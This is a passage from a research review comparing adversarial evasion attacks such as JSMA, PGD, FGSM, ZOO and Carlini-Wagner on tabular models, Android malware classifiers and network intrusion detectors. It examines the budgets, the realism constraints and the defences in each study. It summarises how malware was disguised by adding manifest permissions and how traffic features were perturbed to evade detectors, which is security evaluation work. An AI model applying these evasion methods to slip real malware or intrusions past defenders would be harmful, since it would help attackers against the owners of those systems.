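Measures of distance are also much less meaningful for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but it gives the bank a good reason to refuse the loan, so a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

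Intrusion detectors add another obstacle because they compute their features from packets. The attacker can change the packets but rarely has access to the features, so *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) considers attacks on features highly impractical. Padding a packet also changes the byte count, average packet size and rate together. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) therefore treats successful changes to features as evidence of a weakness in the model, without assuming that an attacker could generate traffic with those features.

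### JSMA and Android malware

JSMA fits some of these limits better than PGD does. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapted JSMA to DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each of the 545,333 features is 1 if an app has a certain property, such as a permission, and 0 if it doesn't. L∞ size is useless here because every change has a size of exactly 1, so a budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows all of them. The number of changed features is more informative, because it is roughly the number of edits the attacker has to make.

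The attack could only add features, since removing one might stop the malware from working. The additions were limited to entries in the app's manifest, a file that lists the app's components and permissions, because each entry takes one line and does not interfere with the code. Grosse and colleagues allowed at most 20 additions, while the average malicious app had 62 features.

In each round, the attack adds the permitted feature that raises the "benign" probability fastest, and it stops if none would raise it. JSMA's increasing map would pick the same feature if it were computed from softmax probabilities.

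The attack disguised between 35% and 84% of the malware a network had detected, depending on the network and the proportion of malware in its training batches. It added 10.5 to 17.8 features on average, depending on the network. Grosse and colleagues put the typical success rate at 60% to 80%, below JSMA's 97% on MNIST, and attribute the difference to the tighter restrictions. A derivative also predicts the effect of a change less accurately when a feature can only change from 0 to 1.

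In 2016, Grosse and colleagues tried to defend their small networks by training them on the manifest features alone, hoping that fewer features would give the attacker fewer options. Instead, the attack's success rate rose, to 99% in the worst case. The networks could no longer use the features from the app's code, which the attacker was not allowed to change.

The argument for changing few features also applies to network traffic. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) rates JSMA as the most practical of the attacks it tested, and PGD and FGSM as less suitable because they tend to change every feature. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples in that study were invalid. But the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the fewest invalid examples, so validity doesn't depend only on how few features an attack changes. JSMA can still make a record inconsistent by raising a byte count without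 changing the rate.

Adding constraints to an attack helps only to the extent that they are complete. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score to Mitigate Evasion Adversarial Attacks on Flow-Based ML-NIDS* (2024) discusses an earlier study by Alhussien and colleagues, who built many rules of network traffic into their attacks. Even so, 25% of their Carlini-Wagner examples did not resemble valid traffic.

### Eight attacks transferred from one network

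Alatawi provides the broadest comparison on network traffic that includes JSMA, PGD and ZOO. The dataset contains 6.3 million flows (summaries of network connections), of which 18.2% are malicious. Alatawi trained a small neural network and 14 other detectors, including decision trees, forests and linear models. Alatawi then used eight evasion attacks to alter malicious flows to fool the neural network, and tested the same altered flows on all 15 models. An attack succeeded if a model classified the altered flow as normal.

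PGD, FGSM and DeepFool did best, with median success rates between 0.82 and 0.88 across the models. HopSkipJump averaged 0.53 and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack 0.47. ZOO's average was lower, and JSMA and the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest medians.

Defences reversed much of this order. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several detectors, cut JSMA's success rate to 0.13 and that of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack to 0.09, but left PGD at 0.98 and FGSM at 0.95. Adversarial training cut PGD to 0.05 and FGSM to 0.03, but left ZOO at 0.44 and the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack at 0.39. An adversarially trained ensemble stopped every attack except ZOO, which still had a success rate of 0.27.

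Alatawi used "adversarial training" in an unusual sense, adding a third class, "adversarial", and training the detectors to recognise examples from the same eight attacks used in the test. The low figures for PGD therefore show that detectors can learn to recognise these particular PGD examples. Alatawi did not try attacking the detectors directly, which is how Carlini and Wagner had easily evaded an MNIST classifier with a similar extra class.

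A separate classifier, which had to identify the attack behind each altered flow, made almost no mistakes on PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and ZOO. This is consistent with ZOO's success against the ensemble, because the separate classifier only has to distinguish ZOO's examples from those of other attacks, while the ensemble has to distinguish them from normal traffic.

The paper gives two values for the average success rate before any defence, 0.41 in the abstract and conclusion and 0.56 in the section on defences. Its other results support 0.56. The test set contained 230,879 unaltered malicious flows and 205,224 altered ones. On average, the models detected 87% of the unaltered flows and 67% of both kinds together, so they must have detected about 44% of the altered ones and missed about 56%.

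The same calculation gives a success rate of about 0.82 on the neural network itself, 0.71 on the random forest and 0.25 on LightGBM, another model built from decision trees. So the choice of target mattered about as much as the choice of attack.

The success rate counts every altered flow that a model classifies as normal, even if the model also misclassified the original. The models missed 13% of unaltered malicious flows on average, and one linear model missed 57%. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score about 0.13 on average.

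### Is the ranking a ranking of attacks?

Alatawi used a common configuration of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for all eight attacks but does not state their budgets or perturbation sizes. PGD and FGSM may have done best partly because they changed the flows more.

The setting also favours attacks that go well past the class boundary. Suppose the neural network classifies a flow as normal when some feature exceeds 0.50, and another detector uses a threshold of 0.55. A minimum-norm attack on the neural network stops at about 0.51, which doesn't fool the other detector. PGD with a budget large enough to reach 0.70 fools both. The Carlini-Wagner attacks, ZOO and HopSkipJump look for small perturbations, and JSMA stops as soon as the prediction changes.

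DeepFool doesn't fit this explanation, because it also looks for the nearest boundary yet transferred about as well as PGD. Its settings may have pushed its examples further past the boundary than those of the other minimum-norm attacks, but this is a guess without the perturbation sizes.

ZOO had a further disadvantage because it never queried its target models. *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) used ZOO similarly, with an ensemble as the surrogate. Such tests measure how well ZOO's examples transfer, but reveal little about how well it works as a black-box attack.

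Alatawi changed features rather than packets, and left compliance with network protocol rules to future work. The paper fairly describes its results as a test of the models' sensitivity.

### What the attacker is allowed to touch

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran a more restricted test on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a common intrusion detection dataset. The attacks could change only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could plausibly influence, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets. They could not change the victim's replies. After each attack, Zaro rounded whole-number features and kept every value within the range of the training data.

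The budget applies to features on a logarithmic scale. At ε = 0.2, a typical feature can roughly double, and at ε = 0.5 it can grow about fivefold. The table gives the share of altered malicious flows that each detector still caught at ε = 0.5:

| Attack | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, transferred from a surrogate | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
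| PGD, white-box | Not applicable | Not applicable | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| SimBA, using queries | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

XGBoost combines many decision trees, and the other two new models are neural networks. On the convolutional network (1D-CNN), an attacker with direct access did far better than one who relied on transfer. SimBA, which needs only the model's scores, did at least as well as white-box PGD, though Zaro tested it on a smaller sample with a different mix of attack types. A query-based attack can therefore be strong on network data when it can query its target, and this is another reason not to judge ZOO by how well it transfers.

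The attacks had almost no effect on the tree models. To check that this wasn't due to weak attacks, Zaro used an exact search, which either finds a successful perturbation or proves that none exists. At ε = 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of the tested flows were safe on the random forest and 100.0% on XGBoost. Zaro suggests, but didn't verify, that the trees rely on features the attacker couldn't change. The rise to 99% in Grosse and colleagues' experiment, where the networks used only features of the kind the attacker could add, gives this explanation some support.

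Raj, Bastian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about random forests in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). They made FGSM and PGD examples on a convolutional network and transferred them to a random forest that was 99.98% accurate on unaltered data. With a budget of only 0.01, the forest's accuracy fell by 73 percentage points. The convolutional network kept 95.5%, although the examples were made to fool it. Raj and colleagues recommend convolutional networks over random forests.

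Raj and colleagues' choice of features may explain much of the disagreement. Their 30 features included an identifier for each flow, the port numbers and the time of the connection. Zaro had removed some of these because they can reveal the correct label. Researchers usually record different attacks at different times, so a forest can learn to recognise an attack by its time. If the times have a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 can shift a flow by 14 minutes, which may be enough to move it into the period when another attack was recorded. Raj and colleagues also asked their models to name the type of attack, so a forest that mistook one kind of scan for another would be counted as wrong even though it would still raise an alarm.

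Zaro also found that between 74% and 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack and budget, broke a fixed relation of the kind described above. Zaro then repeated the main attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The results barely changed, so the invalid examples had not exaggerated the weakness much in this case. At ε = 0.5, the convolutional network caught 20.7% of SimBA's flows instead of 18.7%. The repaired flows obey eight such relations, but some may still not match any real sequence of packets.

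### Success against imperceptibility

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five white-box attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) on logistic regression and three neural networks. It used 11 datasets, including census records, house prices and wine quality. It did not test JSMA, ZOO or HCLU.

The study measured success rates, how many features changed, how far the row moved, whether it became an outlier, and how much the attack changed features that normally vary little. FGSM, BIM and PGD had the highest success rates but made conspicuous changes. On the census data, nearly all of their examples were outliers, compared with 20% to 46% for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini-Wagner. He and colleagues judged DeepFool the best compromise. Carlini-Wagner examples stayed closest to the originals but often failed to fool the model.

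FGSM did about as well as PGD on many of the purely numerical datasets. This suggests the loss was close to linear over the distances involved, or that the budgets were large enough for a crude attack to succeed.

The distances are less comparable than they look, because PGD and BIM probably had different budgets. He and colleagues say they used a budget of 0.3 for PGD, BIM and FGSM in this part of the study, but their appendix lists 1 for PGD and 0.1 for BIM for one transformer model on a breast cancer dataset. PGD's average L2 distance on that model was 2.11, and BIM's was 0.34. With 30 features scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.3 allows an L2 distance of at most 0.3 × √30 = 1.64, so PGD's average is too large for the stated budget. He and colleagues attribute the gap between the two attacks to the way PGD searches, but the different budgets are a more likely reason.

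On the neural networks, PGD also altered about half of the category columns, while the other attacks left nearly all of them unchanged. This may not mean that PGD is better at changing categories, because its random start could produce the same result without any help from the gradient. Clipping removes the random change whenever it would push a 0 below 0 or a 1 above 1, which happens about half the time. The other columns would be left with invalid values, such as 0.17 where only 0 or 1 is allowed.

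Two other results depended on the settings. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only 10 steps at each value of c, whereas its creators had used 10,000, so it may have failed because it stopped too early. On a particle physics dataset, BIM's success rate against one transformer fell from 100% to about 40% as its budget grew. He and colleagues traced this drop to the step size, and it disappeared when they used more and smaller steps.

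### Counting only realistic changes

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, built a tool called AURORA that gives unrealistic examples less weight. They tested it on CatBoost, another model built from decision trees, which classified network flows using two numerical features and two categories, the protocol and the state of the connection. For some attacks they also made a constrained version, which rounds whole numbers and keeps only one option in each category. A2PM is an attack designed for tabular data. The table gives the share of 1,000 predictions that each untargeted attack changed:

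| Attack | Predictions changed | After AURORA's adjustment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, original | 81.8% | 0.12% | 193 s |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 42.9% | 42.9% | 196 s |
| A2PM | 89.2% | 89.2% | 0.17 s |
| ZOO, original or constrained | 0% | 0% | About 2 s |

The original HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 into columns that should contain 0 or 1. The 0.12% figure is a penalised score, not the share of valid examples. AURORA compares the distance an attack moved the data, here 147, with a threshold of about 4, and multiplies the success rate by a factor that shrinks as the distance grows.

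ZOO ran with default settings and found no adversarial examples, as one would expect on decision trees with such a small step. Neither this study nor Alatawi's tested ZOO under conditions that suited it.

AURORA defines realism loosely. Replacing one category with another counts as a distance of 2, and nearly all of the threshold of 4 comes from allowing this for both categorical features, protocol and connection state. An attack can therefore change both and still count as realistic. Silva and colleagues do not test whether the malicious connection would still work after such a change, and they leave relations between features to future work. A2PM's 89.2% success rate is for rows in a valid format, and the rate for working attacks may be much lower.

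Unsuitable attacks can also make a model look safe. With the original attacks, AURORA gave CatBoost a worst-case robustness score of 73 out of 100, because it discounted those attacks' unrealistic successes. With the constrained attacks and A2PM, the score was 13.

Alatawi reports that PGD and FGSM often fool tabular models and that DeepFool is a serious competitor, and He and colleagues agree. He and colleagues also find, as do Silva and colleagues, that attacks designed for images often reach their high success rates with rows that look wrong or could not exist. Zaro's repaired flows show that realistic constraints need not weaken an attack, but HopSkipJump lost about half of its success when Silva and colleagues constrained it. The effect of a constraint therefore has to be measured for each attack and dataset, and these studies do not measure it for JSMA on modern tabular models.
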